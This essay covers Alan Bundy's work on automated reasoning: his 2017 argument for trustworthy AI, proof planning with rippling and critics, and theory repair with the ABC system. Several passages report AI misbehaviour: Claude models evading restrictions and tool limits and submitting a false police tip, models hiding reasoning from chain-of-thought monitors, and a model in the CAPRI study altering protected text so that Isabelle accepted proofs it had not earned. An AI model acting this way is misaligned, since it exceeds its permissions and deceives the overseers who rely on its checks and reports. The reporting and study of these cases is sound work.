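# Alan Bundy's automated reasoning and what it offers trustworthy AI

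## What Bundy asks of a machine that people rely on

Alan Bundy (born 1947) is a British computer scientist who works on automated reasoning, the branch of artificial intelligence that develops programs to construct and check proofs. He studied mathematics at the University of Leicester, where he earned a doctorate in mathematical logic in 1971. He has worked at the University of Edinburgh since then and became a professor there in 1990. He is known mainly for proof planning, a way of guiding a computer's search for a proof, and for programs that repair faulty logical theories. In 2007 he won both the Herbrand Award, a prize for contributions to automated deduction, and the IJCAI Award for Research Excellence. The Royal Society elected him a Fellow in 2012.

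Bundy has also written for a wider audience about how far people should trust machines. He wants AI systems to recognize their own limits, warn their users, explain themselves and be open to verification. Verification has a technical meaning in his field and is related to three other terms.

### Proof, specification, verification and induction

A formal proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. One such rule is that B follows from "if A then B" and A. The rules refer only to the form of the sentences, so a machine can check the proof without understanding what the sentences mean.

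A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, a first attempt might require the output to be in ascending order. That is too weak, because a program that discards its input and returns an empty list would meet it. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input, each the same number of times. Proving that a program meets its specification won't reveal an omission like this, because the proof covers only the written specification, which may differ from what its writer had in mind.

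Formal verification means proving that a system, as modelled, meets its specification in every case the model covers. Testing a sorting program on a million lists leaves all other lists untested, whereas a proof can cover every list. But the proof shows that the real system meets its specification only if the model's assumptions hold. An engineer who verifies a car's braking program, for example, may assume that the distance sensor reads correctly. If the sensor fails, the car can crash even though the proof is valid.

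Lists can be of any length, so nobody can check them one at a time. Proof by induction gets round this with two arguments: a base case, for the simplest object, and a step case, which shows that if the claim holds for one object it holds for the next one up. Take the claim that joining two lists produces a list whose length is the sum of their lengths:

len(app(x, y)) = len(x) + len(y)

Here app joins y to the end of x, and h::t stands for a list with first item h and remainder t. Joining y to the empty list gives y, and app(h::t, y) is h::app(t, y). The empty list has length 0, and len(h::t) is 1 + len(t). If x is empty, both sides of the claim equal len(y), which settles the base case. For the step case, assume the claim for t (this assumption is the induction hypothesis) and prove it for h::t:

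len(app(h::t, y)) = len(h::app(t, y)) = 1 + len(app(t, y)) = 1 + (len(t) + len(y)) = len(h::t) + len(y)

The third equality uses the hypothesis. The last regroups the addition and applies the definition of length in reverse. Programs with loops or recursion usually need this kind of argument because the number of passes has no fixed limit. A mathematician sees at a glance which rewriting to do next, but a computer has many to choose from, and Bundy uses proof planning to narrow the choice.

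### The argument of 2017

*Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Bundy, 2017), an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, replies to warnings from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others that artificial intelligence might end the human race. It argues that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb, and that they endanger individual people rather than humanity as a whole.

Bundy's argument starts from the narrowness of AI systems. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat Garry Kasparov but could not move a piece on a physical board. Boss, the self-driving car with which Carnegie Mellon University and General Motors won a 2007 competition, could only drive. Watson only answered quiz questions, and AlphaGo only played Go. The examples reflect a view Bundy takes from Aaron Sloman, that there are many kinds of intelligence rather than a single scale like IQ. If that is right,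 there is no one point at which machines overtake people, so Bundy thinks the idea of a "singularity" is ill-conceived. He does not rule out general intelligence in principle, but he wrote that he had lived through too many cycles of hype to expect it soon.

His next premise is that people wrongly assume a machine that beats every human at Go is clever in other respects, as a person who did so probably would be. Users then expect the system to work outside its area of expertise, where it goes wrong. A medical diagnosis system might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it was never built to recognise, and he notes that a self-driving car had already crashed in a situation its designers had not anticipated.

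The evidence for this middle step is thin. The medical case is hypothetical, Bundy gives no details of the crash, and he cites no study of how users judge a system's range. A car can crash in an unanticipated situation whether or not its driver overestimated it. Inferring general cleverness from skill at Go is a plausible mistake that most readers will recognise, but Bundy does not show how often people make it or how much harm results.

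Bundy thinks dumb machines could threaten humanity in one way, which is if people gave them authority over weapons of mass destruction. His example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller proposed in 1983. In his account, satellites were to detect a Soviet launch and x-ray lasers were to destroy the missiles before they reached orbit. This had to happen within seconds, so no human could take part in the decision. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely result was a false alarm, which would trigger the nuclear war that the shield was supposed to prevent. Earlier warning systems had raised alarms at a rising moon and a flock of geese, among other things, but with those systems a person could call off retaliation. He recalls that UK Ministry of Defence scientists working on the project admitted to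 a group from Edinburgh that they shared the critics' analysis.

This is a participant's recollection, and Bundy does not explain how a mistaken laser shot would lead to war. It is still a better example than the diagnosis program because it shows two separate failures. When something happened that their designers had not expected, the warning systems mistook it for an attack, but that alone did no lasting harm. The proposed shield would have removed the person who could catch the mistake. Bundy sees a similar weakness in the "flash crash" of 2010, when a financial system run by secret, competing and very fast programs collapsed.

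### Five demands

The remedies come in a single dense paragraph of the Viewpoint. They separate into five:

1. An AI system needs an internal model of its own scope and limitations, so that it can recognise when a task falls outside them.
2. When that happens it must warn its users, either that it needs human help or that they should not be using it in this situation at all. Bundy places the duty on the designers.
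3. It must be able to explain its reasoning in a way that users can "understand and assent to".
4. Designers must be able to verify it, and for this they will have to develop new software engineering techniques.
5. The explanations, warnings and verifications must keep pace with the system as it improves itself.

The warnings can only be as good as the program's model of its own scope, which is hard to build. Suppose a diagnosis program covers two hundred diseases. A patient with some other disease may match one of them fairly well, and the program will then report a confident diagnosis with no warning. To avoid this, it would need some representation of what its list leaves out. The third demand, for an explanation the user can assent to, implies that the user can also reject it, so the explanation has to include enough of the actual grounds for the user to spot a mistake.

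Elsewhere in the same article, Bundy expects automation to proceed through coalitions of narrow systems, with human workers who coordinate them, recognise when a task is beyond one of them, and handle unusual cases themselves. Presumably he wants machines to warn of their limits and workers to watch for them too, though he does not discuss what happens if workers come to rely on the warnings and stop checking for themselves.

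Bundy is cautious about the fourth demand. He writes that AI systems are "inherently hard to verify" because their behaviour is open-ended. He does not present proof planning as the remedy, or symbolic AI in general (the tradition of representing knowledge in explicit logical statements, which includes his own research). The only link he draws is that computer scientists already worry about program correctness in any safety-critical system. Reading his technical work as an answer to his own demands is a natural interpretation, because program verification is a central use of inductive proof, but Bundy does not make it in the Viewpoint.

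Myriam Abramson, a reader from Arlington, Virginia, objected in the magazine's letters pages that it was wrong to infer from the narrow design of four well-known programs that smart machines are harmless. She wrote that deep learning had made computer vision and speech recognition comparable to human performance, and that she could imagine general intelligence spreading through communication networks and tens of millions of connected devices. She also pointed to a DeepMind program that saw the board and moved the pieces itself. Bundy replied that she had missed his point. He said AI systems were narrow because nobody had yet achieved general intelligence, a goal that "still looks distant", and that her letter was an example of how easily people extrapolate from spectacular success in one area.

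Abramson was right that four examples cannot establish that machines will remain narrow, and Bundy's reply relies instead on a forecast. But her own claim that smart machines threaten humanity "in indirect ways" is no better supported, since she does not say what those ways are.

### From designers' duties to regulation

Bundy was also part of a research group on who enforces designers' duties. He was a co-investigator from November 2020 to October 2024 in the Governance and Regulation Node of the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Research projects within AIAI* (2024). The roboticist Subramanian Ramamoorthy led the node, which was one of seven. The others dealt with trust, responsibility, resilience, security, functionality and verifiability.

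The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation* (2020) uses the example of an autopilot to explain the problem. Much of aviation regulation assumes a pilot who anticipates every eventuality and can take control at any time. As machines make more of the decisions, that assumption weakens, and it becomes harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong. The project aimed to produce a framework for certifying autonomous systems, with software tools for regulators and developers, and to study how and why such systems fail. These aims are close to the Viewpoint, particularly its call for new software engineering techniques and its concern about removing the human from the loop. However, they belong to a large collaboration across law, social science and computing, so they cannot be taken as a statement of Bundy's own position.

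### The demands without the narrow machines

General-purpose models have made the Viewpoint's picture of AI outdated. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes current reasoning models as able to operate computers, collaborate with people and each other, and carry out research projects. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and has an interest in the matter, but the description is accurate. Bundy predicted a "zoo" of diverse machines, each with the intelligence its task required. He also called the threat from superhuman intelligence "very remote", mainly because existing systems were narrow, a reason that no longer holds.

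The five demands need much less than the premise he drew them from. They need only that a system fail somewhere and that its users cannot easily tell where. In this respect Deep Blue was the easy case, since nobody would have asked it for medical advice. A model that accepts any request in ordinary English gives its users no such indication, and they may discover a limit only by running into it. So the demand for a model of scope has become more pressing, and also harder to meet. (This applies Bundy's reasoning to systems he was not writing about.)

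Warnings are a different matter, because they assume that a system which detects a limit will then stop or ask. In October 2026 the company that develops the Claude models described cases where this did not happen. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
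- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it finds a way round the obstacle instead of stopping, as it should.

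Bundy uses "scope" to mean what a system is competent to do, whereas a token, a fee or a limit on a tool marks what it has permission to do. A program can meet his first demand, by having an exact model of its own abilities, and still do things it isn't permitted to do. "Too dumb" also seems the wrong diagnosis for a model that exploits a flaw to get past a barrier. One could reply that Claude was dumb about norms. Bundy argues similarly in the Viewpoint, where he says that various threats listed by two other computer scientists are cases of AI being too dumb. But if every failure counts as dumbness, none could be evidence against his thesis.

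Another case in the Fortune report is closer to what Bundy had in mind. The model Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026 it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. Anthropic told the police about the tip in October, and they found it in the site's records, marked as spam. The second demand addresses situations like this, where a system acts in a setting that calls for human judgment and gives no warning.

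The closest thing to an explanation that current models offer is the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works towards an answer. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examines how much an overseer can learn from that text. They measured how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how far it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models reasoned better without writing when their base models were better at predicting text, and some architectural changes also helped. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text generated by other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they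 grow more intelligent.

That is a problem for the third demand and a bigger one for the fifth. If the reasoning that produced an answer never appears as text, a user who accepts the written explanation may be accepting something other than that reasoning. Bundy asked that explanations keep pace with capability, but the gains in prediction that make a model more capable also let it do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

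His remark about verification has held up best. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) states in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and it reports that several properties that make the systems monitorable are weakening. Part of the difficulty is specification. A sorting program can be specified in two clauses, but nobody has a comparable statement of what a general assistant must do with an arbitrary request, so there is nothing definite to prove. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" therefore seek proofs of more limited safety properties. Bundy's own research began with the more tractable part of the problem, which is finding a proof when the specification is already known.

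## Proof planning and rippling

A computer can't in practice rely on finding a proof by trying every sequence of permitted steps, because the number of sequences grows too fast. If ten steps are possible at each point, there are 10^20 sequences of twenty steps, and a twenty-step proof is a short one. Equations can also send a program in circles, since it can regroup (a + b) + c as a + (b + c), change it back and repeat this for ever. Induction is harder still, because the prover often needs a lemma (another statement that it proves along the way) or a more general goal, and there are infinitely many candidates for each.

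In September 1972 Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who worked in the same Edinburgh unit as Bundy, began work on a program that could handle much of this. Moore and Wirth (2013) write in *Automation of Mathematical Induction as part of the History of Logic* that until 1973 people thought induction too creative to automate. The program chose its steps by heuristics, or rules of thumb, which worked well. But in *The Use of Explicit Plans to Guide Inductive Proofs*, the 1988 paper that introduced proof planning, Bundy noted that published descriptions did not always explain why the heuristics worked or why they came in a particular order. He wanted the heuristics made explicit enough that a program could predict when they would succeed and repair them when they failed.

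### Tactics, methods and critics

A tactic is a program that carries out a sequence of proof steps. Provers already had tactics, and Bundy added the method, a description of a tactic. A method's preconditions are the conditions under which the tactic applies, and its effects are what will be true if it succeeds. A planner builds a proof plan by linking methods so that the effects of earlier ones satisfy the preconditions of later ones. The planner therefore searches through combinations of methods instead of individual rules of logic.

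A tactic can still fail when its preconditions hold. In Bundy's example, s(x) means x + 1, and a rule rewrites even(s(s(x))) as even(x). The expression even(s(x)) meets the preconditions of his rewriting tactic, but it has only one s, so no rule matches it. He pointed out that making the preconditions strict enough to guarantee success would, in practice, mean running the tactic unofficially first to see whether it worked.

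Critics, a later addition to proof planning, are like methods, except that their preconditions describe typical failures and they contain instructions for patching the proof. A critic may generalise the conjecture, suggest a lemma, split the problem into cases or switch to another form of induction.

In Bundy's plan for induction, an induction method divides the conjecture into a base case and a step case. The planner simplifies the base case using the definitions. In the step case, rippling rewrites the goal until a copy of the induction hypothesis appears in it, and a method called fertilization then applies the hypothesis.

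### Reversing a list

Bundy, in *A Critique of Proof Planning*, illustrates rippling with two programs that reverse a list. Here <> joins two lists and nil is the empty list. As before, h :: t has first item h and remainder t. The naive program, rev, reverses the remainder and joins the first item to the end:

```
rev(h :: t)  =  rev(t) <> (h :: nil)
rev(nil)     =  nil
```

The faster one, qrev, moves items one at a time to the front of a second list, called the accumulator:

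```
qrev(h :: t, l)  =  qrev(t, h :: l)
qrev(nil, l)     =  l
```

The conjecture that relates them is

```
rev(k) <> l  =  qrev(k, l)
```

If k = [1,2] and l = [3], then rev([1,2]) on the left is [2,1], and joining [3] to it gives [2,1,3]. On the right, qrev([1,2], [3]) becomes qrev([2], [1,3]), then qrev(nil, [2,1,3]), which is [2,1,3].

The proof is by induction on k. When k is nil, both sides equal l. For the step case, the hypothesis is rev(t) <> L = qrev(t, L), where L can be any list. The goal is the same claim with h :: t in place of t.

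Rippling marks how the goal differs from the hypothesis. A wave-front is a piece of the goal that the hypothesis lacks, and braces enclose it below. Inside the braces, underscores mark the part that does belong to the hypothesis. The goal without its wave-fronts is the skeleton. The corner brackets around l mark a sink, a place that can absorb a wave-front, because the hypothesis holds for every value of L. The planner annotates its rewrite rules in the same way:

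```
rev({H :: _T_})      ⇒  {_rev(T)_ <> (H :: nil)}
qrev({H :: _T_}, L)  ⇒  qrev(T, {H :: _L_})
{_X_ <> Y} <> Z      ⇒  X <> {Y <> _Z_}
```

The rules for rev and qrev come from their definitions. The rule for <> says that joining lists is associative, meaning that the grouping makes no difference. In the step case, the planner can rewrite each side of the goal separately. The left side takes three steps:

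```
rev({h :: _t_}) <> ⌊l⌋               the left side of the goal
{_rev(t)_ <> (h :: nil)} <> ⌊l⌋      by the rev rule
rev(t) <> ⌊(h :: nil) <> l⌋          by the associativity rule
rev(t) <> ⌊h :: l⌋                   by the definition of <>
```

The right side takes one:

```
qrev({h :: _t_}, ⌊l⌋)                the right side of the goal
qrev(t, ⌊h :: l⌋)                    by the qrev rule
```

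On the left, the rev rule moves the wave-front outwards, past rev, and the associativity rule then moves it into the sink. On the right, the qrev rule moves the wave-front sideways into the sink in one step. Both sinks now hold h :: l, so the two sides match the hypothesis with L = h :: l, which completes the proof. For k = [1,2] and l = [3], these steps reduce the claim to rev([2]) <> [1,3] = qrev([2], [1,3]), which is the same claim about a shorter list.

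An ordinary rewriting program could have applied associativity in either direction at several points. Rippling allows a rule only if the wave-front in the rule matches one in the goal, and a sideways move only if there is a sink to receive the wave-front. In *Rippling*, Bundy, Stevens and colleagues (1992) found that two rules seldom apply to the same wave-front, and that when they do, the alternatives often lead to similar proofs.

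The markings also ensure that rippling stops. An expression has a finite number of levels, and each outward move takes a wave-front at least one level closer to the top while the skeleton stays the same. A wave-front can turn inwards towards a sink but cannot turn outwards again, so it eventually runs out of moves. This holds even when the planner uses one equation in both directions. In *Adventures in Mathematical Reasoning*, Walsh (2020) recalls proving with David Basin that a general calculus of rippling terminates, given a suitable measure of progress. The result doesn't cover the whole prover, which may keep generating lemmas and starting new inductions forever.

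### A stuck proof and its critic

Now suppose the user asks only for the special case in which the accumulator starts empty:

```
rev(k)  =  qrev(k, nil)
```

This looks easier but is harder to prove. The hypothesis is now rev(t) = qrev(t, nil). The left side of the goal ripples to rev(t) <> (h :: nil) as before. On the right, the qrev rule would produce qrev(t, h :: nil), but the hypothesis applies only when the accumulator is nil. There is no sink, so the preconditions for the move are not met and the proof stops.

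The position of the failure shows what is missing. A critic finds that a fixed value, nil, stands where rippling needed a sink, and it puts a new variable l there. It doesn't yet know how l should enter the rest of the equation, so it writes a conjecture with two unknown functions, F and G:

```
F(rev(k), l)  =  qrev(k, G(l))
```

Induction and rippling start again on this incomplete statement. After the rev rule, the left side is F(rev(t) <> (h :: nil), l). For the associativity rule to apply, F must join something to the end of its first argument, which settles part of F. The remaining wave-fronts must end up in sinks, and the simplest way is for F to join l itself and for G to return l unchanged. The conjecture is now rev(k) <> l = qrev(k, l), the general theorem proved above. Setting l to nil gives back the special case, since joining nil to a list leaves it unchanged.

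In what Bundy calls middle-out reasoning, the planner postpones a choice that has infinitely many options, works on the middle of the proof, and lets the later steps determine the choice. This can produce a statement that is too general and therefore false. In *Extensions to a Generalization Critic for Inductive Proof*, Ireland and Bundy use a program that looks for counterexamples to remove such statements.

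Other critics suggest lemmas. When a prover failed to show that reversing a list twice restores it, a critic Walsh wrote proposed the lemma it needed, that adding y to the end of a list and then reversing the result gives y followed by the reverse of the original list.

### The plan and the proof

A mistake in a method can waste time, but in a well-designed system it cannot produce a false theorem. A tactic can only call on the prover's rules of logic, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every use of them. If a programmer mistyped the qrev rule so that it lost the item h, the planner might find a plan for a false claim, but the tactic would fail at the step that the definition of qrev does not support. The markings play no part in the logic either. Walsh reports that he and Basin proved that every annotated derivation corresponds to one in the ordinary theory, without annotations.

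The guarantee depends on running the plan through a kernel, and some proof planners did not do this. In *A Proof Planning Framework For Isabelle*, Dixon (2005) notes that λClam, an Edinburgh planner, had no connection to a prover that could check its plans. His system, IsaPlanner, carries out each step in the Isabelle prover as it plans, so its theorems depend only on Isabelle's kernel.

Bundy demands explanations that users can assent to, so it also matters whether a person can follow the plan. For the associativity of addition, λClam produced a twelve-page plan, while IsaPlanner produced a one-page plan in a language that people can read and Isabelle can check. Bundy argues that methods divide a long proof into meaningful pieces, and that users can see from the preconditions why a step did or did not apply. He concedes that users must first learn terms such as "wave-front". A clear plan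 may still fail when the kernel checks it, and people may be unable to read a formal proof that passes.

### Tests on lists, arithmetic and a microprocessor

In *Productive use of failure in inductive proof*, Ireland and Bundy (1996) set out to automate steps that most inductive provers left to their users, such as finding missing lemmas and generalisations. The most telling test of this approach comes from their work on the extended critic. Another research group, developing parallel programs, had failed to prove a conjecture by hand and passed it on as a challenge. The conjecture was that applying a function to every item of a list gives the same result as cutting the list into pieces, applying the function to each piece and joining the results. The cutting program used a counter that started at 1 and a temporary list that started empty. Both fixed values blocked rippling, so the critic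 replaced them with two new variables, which produced the required generalisation without human help. This is a single case, but nobody had designed the critic around it, because the problem came from outsiders who needed the answer.

Dixon tested rippling more systematically. He wrote 32 versions of basic arithmetic, which differed in how they defined addition, multiplication and powers, and tested nine varieties of rippling on 2,944 problems each, including false statements of the kind users type by mistake. Each attempt had five seconds and no ready-made lemmas. Rippling with a simple measure of progress, the total distance from the wave-fronts to their destinations, was the fastest and tied for the most theorems proved. The definitions strongly affected the results. On average, 84% of the varieties solved a problem in the easiest version of arithmetic, and 54% did in the hardest. In a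 separate comparison, a theorem about powers of infinite numbers took λClam more than five minutes and IsaPlanner two seconds. Dixon attributes the difference largely to storing intermediate results.

These experiments compare kinds of rippling with each other. Dixon left the comparison with ordinary simplification to future work, so they don't show that rippling is better. His own example suggests that the two would perform similarly in some cases. A person can prove the same theorem about powers by induction and simplification alone, after supplying a few lemmas. The difference is that IsaPlanner found its lemmas automatically. Dixon did not implement the critics that depend on rippling, and he cites earlier work in which adding more ways of guessing lemmas did not necessarily help, because it could greatly enlarge the search.

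The largest test was a microprocessor called the Gordon computer, a simple machine that other researchers had already used as a test case. Francisco Cantu-Ortiz, Bundy, Smaill and Basin (1996) describe the work in *Experiments in Automating Hardware Verification Using Inductive Proof Planning*. The planner builds a specialised tactic for each circuit, and the user supplies the specification and sometimes lemmas. In *Proof Planning for Automating Hardware Verification*, Cantu-Ortiz (1997) reports that the planner took about 36 minutes to find a plan and the prover took about 274 minutes to carry it out. The prover spent most of that time checking that expressions had the right type.

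The human work took about 560 hours. Cantu-Ortiz spent 120 of them understanding the machine and writing the specification, 160 on methods, tactics and lemmas, and 280 on improving the planner. He argues that most of this work only had to be done once. There is some support for that, since the new verification took an hour of his time after he replaced one of the processor's instructions with another that did nothing. But that was a very small change, and he only conjectures that the approach would scale to commercial designs.

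### Bundy's criticisms of his own method

Bundy had hoped that a planner would complete a plan before running any of it, but in his critique he calls this impossible in practice. Whether rippling applies depends on the exact form of the goal, and the simplest way to find that form is to run the preceding tactics. Planning and execution therefore alternate. A researcher named Horn dropped planning altogether in his system, Oyster2, which ran a tactic whenever its preconditions held. Oyster2 did about as well as early versions of Clam, the Edinburgh planner.

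This result is damaging because it suggests that the early successes came from well-chosen preconditions and that planning added nothing. Bundy accepts this for systems that run each tactic as soon as it applies. But he replies that middle-out reasoning lets a planner leave part of a statement open and fill it in later, which Horn's triggers could not do. He says this recovers only a small part of the original idea, and he makes critics the top priority for further research.

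A second problem is that the plan space is incomplete, so some theorems have no proof that the available methods can build. Breakthroughs in mathematics often need a new kind of argument, and Bundy mentions Gödel's incompleteness theorems as an example. Proof critics bring more theorems within reach, but not all of them. Bundy suggests applying a single rule of logic at random when everything else has failed. This would restore completeness in theory, but he expects it to find new lines of proof rarely, if at all, so it would do little for hard theorems.

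He also warns that researchers tend to design a method around a handful of examples. The system then accumulates narrow methods and fails on new problems, and reviewers have reason to suspect that the researchers tuned it to the cases they report. He recommends testing on large, varied sets of problems from independent sources and recording how often the system uses each method. Dixon's thousands of problems partly meet this recommendation, though they all concern equations in one small area of arithmetic.

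### Language models and proof checkers

AI systems now find proofs of major open problems, and Lean, a proof checker with a small kernel, has verified some of these proofs. A trained model does the searching that hand-written methods used to do, and a separate program still checks the result. Separating search from checking predates proof planning, so it isn't evidence that these systems descend from Bundy's work.

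Language models now also do some of the tasks that Bundy gave to critics. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025) investigates whether these models can suggest the lemmas that induction proofs about hardware need, which is usually work for experienced engineers. As with a critic's suggestions, the prover must prove each lemma before using it.

*CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model repairs failed Isabelle proofs. The paper does not trace the system to proof planning. The researchers took twelve failed proofs from four projects and tried each one three times under each of five procedures, for a total of 180 runs. The model produced 138 valid repairs. It succeeded more often when it could make up to four attempts and see Isabelle's error messages than when it had a single attempt, but the improvement was mostly on problems it sometimes solved with a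 single attempt. The projects were the researchers' own, so the success rate may not carry over to other proofs.

Isabelle accepted 144 of the final versions, but only 138 were valid repairs. In the other six, the model had changed text it was not allowed to change. In one case it added the conclusion it was supposed to prove as an assumption, which made the proof trivial. In the other five it deleted protected text around the proof. Isabelle made no error, because the proofs in each altered file were valid. A generalisation critic also changes the theorem, but it substitutes a stronger statement that implies the original. The model had instead weakened the theorem or removed material that the developer wanted to keep.

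Woodcock and colleagues caught these cases with a second program that compares the files before and after the repair and rejects any change outside the permitted region. They also tried letting the model return only the body of the proof. It then produced 29 valid repairs in 36 runs and made no forbidden changes, compared with 31 repairs and three forbidden changes when it could edit the whole file.

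## Repairing faulty theories

A critic can patch a failed proof, but it takes the definitions in the problem as given. If a definition is wrong, a valid proof may lead to a false conclusion. In *Representational change is integral to reasoning*, Bundy and Li (2023) apply this to verification. A proof can cover all cases, but someone must first define "all cases" in logic, a step they warn is "still error prone". They respond by automating the repair of the definitions.

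### A theorem without a definition

Their main example comes from *Proofs and Refutations*, a book by the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos. Leonhard Euler conjectured that every polyhedron satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

Augustin-Louis Cauchy offered a proof in which he removed one face of the polyhedron, stretched the rest flat, cut it into triangles and took triangles away until one was left. For a single triangle, vertices minus edges plus faces is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Only removing the first face had changed the total, lowering it by 1, so the total for the original polyhedron must have been 2.

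A cube with a cube-shaped hole inside it has twice as many vertices, edges and faces as a solid cube, so the formula gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2. Cauchy's procedure also fails, because the hollow cube cannot be stretched flat after losing one face.

Whether this refutes Euler depends on how a polyhedron is defined. If it is a solid bounded by polygons, the hollow cube is a polyhedron and the formula is false. If it is a surface made of polygons, the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other, and each satisfies the formula. Neither Euler nor Cauchy had a formal definition. Bundy and Li think both men generalised from the five Platonic solids and a few other familiar shapes, for which the distinction didn't matter.

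The problem is the concept of a polyhedron itself, so adding or deleting a statement about polyhedra would not solve it. A world model, the description of a system's environment on which a safety proof depends, can have the same problem.

### From failed plans to reformation

Bundy's group first automated changes of this kind for software agents that make plans. *Dynamic, automatic, first-order ontology repair by diagnosis of failed plan execution* (McNeill and Bundy, 2007) describes the Ontology Repair System, which repairs an agent's theory of its surroundings and the vocabulary of that theory, together called its ontology. In the paper's example, an agent plans a researcher's trip to a conference. It expects the registration service to ask whether it has the money, in the form money(agent, 100). The service instead asks about money(agent, credit_card, Amount), and the registration fails.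 The system infers from the extra argument that the method of payment matters, adds that argument to its concept of money, and makes a new plan.

McNeill and Bundy compared different versions of existing ontologies and judged that the system could repair 38.8% of the mismatches between them. The figure rose to 70.8% when they excluded changes to comments, changes they could not classify and changes outside the system's scope. They had tested each kind of repair separately, so these percentages estimate how often the system would apply, not its success in live use. The system assumed that other agents were honest and always treated its own ontology as the one at fault.

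*The Interaction of Representation and Reasoning* (Bundy, 2013) describes reformation, a general method that covers this repair and several others. To use a rule, a prover matches its current goal with the rule's conclusion, filling in variables until the two are identical. The goal bird(tweety) matches bird(X) if X is tweety, but it cannot match penguin(X). Every proof step needs such a match, so making one match fail breaks an unwanted proof, and making the failed matches succeed completes a missing one. Reformation works through the ways matching can succeed or fail and lists the changes to the language that would reverse each result.

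### The ABC system

The ABC system, named for abduction, belief revision and conceptual change, combines reformation with two older techniques. Abduction adds assumptions to explain an observation, and belief revision removes or restricts assumptions that conflict with an observation. Reformation handles conceptual change.

The user supplies a theory written in Datalog, a simple logic of facts and if-then rules about named individuals. Datalog cannot build ever larger expressions out of smaller ones, so a program can always determine whether a theory proves a given fact. ABC relies on this guarantee because it must establish that some facts are unprovable.

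The user also supplies a preferred structure, made up of observations the theory must prove and observations it must not. ABC tries to prove everything in both sets. It finds an incompatibility if the theory proves something observed to be false, and an insufficiency if it fails to prove something observed to be true. For each fault, ABC examines the proof, or the place where the attempted proof stopped, and generates possible repairs. Since a repair can cause a new fault, ABC checks each repaired theory again. It continues until it has removed every fault, run out of repairs or reached its search limit.

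Bundy and Li list 11 repair operations, five for incompatibilities and six for insufficiencies:

| What changes | To block an unwanted proof | To complete a missing proof |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and rules | Delete a fact or rule | Add the missing fact, or add a new rule that leads to it |
| Conditions | Add a condition that the unwanted proof cannot meet | Delete the condition that fails |
| Predicates (names of properties and relations) | Rename a predicate in one fact or rule | Replace the mismatched expression with the one the proof needs |
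| Number of arguments | Add an argument whose values differ where the proof needs a match | Remove the argument that does not match |
| Constants (names of individuals or values) | Put a different constant in one place | Merge two constants, or replace one with a variable |

In the first two rows, the repairs on the left are belief revision and those on the right are abduction. The other three rows are reformation. Bundy and Li doubt that any such list could be complete, because nobody can anticipate every form of repair that people might invent.

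### Tweety the penguin

Li and Bundy, in *An overview of the ABC Repair System for Datalog-like Theories*, work through a standard example in AI. In the theory below, X stands for any individual, and a line without an arrow is a fact:

```
penguin(X)  ⟹  bird(X)
bird(X)     ⟹  feathered(X)
bird(X)     ⟹  fly(X)
bird(polly)
penguin(tweety)
```

The theory must prove feathered(tweety), feathered(polly) and fly(polly). It must not prove fly(tweety), but it does. The prover works backwards from fly(tweety). Tweety flies if Tweety is a bird (the third rule), and Tweety is a bird if Tweety is a penguin (the first rule). One of the facts is that Tweety is a penguin.

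ABC can break this proof by giving "bird" a second argument:

```
penguin(X)       ⟹  bird(X, abnormal)
bird(X, Y)       ⟹  feathered(X)
bird(X, normal)  ⟹  fly(X)
bird(polly, normal)
penguin(tweety)
```

To prove fly(tweety), the prover now needs bird(tweety, normal). The penguin rule yields only bird(tweety, abnormal), and the two constants don't match, so the proof fails. In the feather rule, the second argument is a variable, Y, which matches either constant, so Tweety and Polly both still have feathers. Polly also flies, because the theory lists her as normal.

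Deleting any line of the unwanted proof would also remove other proofs. Without the rule that birds fly, the theory could not prove that Polly flies. ABC could add fly(polly) as a separate fact, which would satisfy the preferred structure, but the theory would then give no reason to expect any other bird to fly. Deleting the rule that penguins are birds, or the fact that Tweety is a penguin, would remove the proof that Tweety has feathers.

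The new argument keeps more of the original knowledge, but whoever adds another bird must now decide whether it is normal. If someone enters an ostrich as normal, the theory will prove that it flies.

### Thirty-nine ways to repair one theory

A second example, which Li, Bundy and Smaill (2018), in *ABC Repair System for Datalog-like Theories*, set out in full, concerns a black swan called Bruce:

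```
german(X)                ⟹  european(X)
european(X) and swan(X)  ⟹  white(X)
german(bruce)
swan(bruce)
```

The theory proves that Bruce is white, which is false, and does not prove that he is black, which is true. It therefore has both kinds of fault. Earlier work on belief revision proposed deleting one of the four lines. Li and colleagues suspect instead that "European" is ambiguous, since it could mean a European variety of swan or a swan that lives in Europe. ABC can separate the two meanings with an extra argument:

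```
german(X, Y)                     ⟹  european(X, Y)
european(X, dummy1) and swan(X)  ⟹  white(X)
german(bruce, dummy_default)
swan(bruce)
black(bruce)
```

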